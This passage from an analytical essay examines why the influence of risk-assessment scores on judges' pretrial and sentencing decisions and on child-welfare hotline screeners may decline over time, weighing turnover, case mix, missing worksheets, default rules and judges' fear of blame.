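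Turnover can change how often a court follows risk scores because judges differ widely in how often they follow them. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, 15 percent of judges follow fewer than 40 percent of release recommendations, while 22 percent follow more than 70 percent. In a court of ten judges with equal caseloads, replacing one who follows 75 percent of recommendations with one who follows 35 percent lowers the court's average by 4 percentage points. Across a state, such changes should mostly cancel out. Turnover would produce a steady decline only if new judges were generally less willing to follow the score than the judges they replaced, perhaps because they had missed the training at its launch.

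A change in the mix of cases is a more serious concern in Kentucky, where a program studied in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) released low-level arrestees automatically. When such a program removes the easiest cases, judges release a smaller share of the people they still see, even if they treat each kind of defendant as before. How much this contributed to the fade depends on when the program expanded and whether the statistics count automatic releases. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found little change in the mix when the state introduced the score, apart from a small drop in the share of defendants under 23. Their checks end in mid-2004, so they can't rule out a later change.

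A score can also lose influence because staff don't calculate it. Only about 70 percent of the Virginia defendants who looked eligible had a score. Some of the gap exists because the researchers could not apply every eligibility rule, but officials at the state's sentencing commission also said that staff were less likely to fill in the worksheet when a prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. If more worksheets were left blank for this reason, the score's effect on sentences would shrink even if no judge had begun to doubt it.

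A researcher could isolate the effect of practice by measuring the jump at the cut-off for judges who have seen different numbers of scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the jump separately for each judge to identify the most responsive courts. The same calculation could be used to compare newly appointed judges with long-serving ones in the same month. If judges follow the score less as they get used to it, the jump should be larger for the newcomers. It should be small for both groups if the cause is a lapse in official attention. Estimates for single judges would be very noisy, so the comparison would have to pool many of them.

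### How far the comparison with a hotline holds

Judges' and screeners' decisions differ less in practice than their formal roles suggest. Formally, a judge decides alone after hearing both sides, while a screener makes a quick recommendation to a supervisor. But *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, describes judges there as short of both information and time. In Virginia, about 88 percent of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often already had the score when they negotiated the sentence. If a judge's sentences seem to follow the score less over time, the reason may be that prosecutors have lost interest in it, just as a screener's record can reflect a supervisor's views.

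The difference in default rules probably matters more. Haim and Vaithianathan, who studied a western county with no default, suggest that agencies worried about the score's influence fading could presume that every high-scoring referral will be investigated unless the team gives reasons for closing it. Allegheny County already does this for its highest scores, and supervisors mostly let the default stand. Judges overrode Kentucky's default much more often. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, also departed from recommendations to release defendants as much as 66 percent of the time.

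The most likely reason is that Kentucky's default favored release, while Allegheny's High-Risk Protocol favors investigation. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. Judges who followed Kentucky's default took that risk, whereas an investigation is easier to defend if a child later comes to harm. Allegheny's Low-Risk Protocol, which makes closing the referral the default, is more like Kentucky's policy. If hotline staff respond to blame as judges do, their use of the score should decline first for the lowest-scoring referrals.

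A little evidence supports this. In the western county, the effect that faded was a drop in investigations of low-risk referrals. Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals on either side of the points where the tool's color changed, much as Stevenson and Doleac did with the cut-off. Crossing from "high" (orange) to "very high" (red) made an investigation more likely. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, although crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly made an investigation less likely.

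Another Virginia result suggests the opposite. A separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended range of sentences. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges used low scores to defend lenient sentences they already thought were right. Screeners could likewise use a low score to justify closing a referral they would otherwise have investigated out of caution. They might then rely on low scores for years, but only when they already wanted to close the referral.

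Screeners also see fewer of their failures than judges do, so if visible failures led Kentucky judges to follow the score less over time, the decline would be smaller among hotline screeners. Habit and lapsed attention don't depend on feedback, so they could weaken a score's influence as easily at a hotline as in a courtroom.
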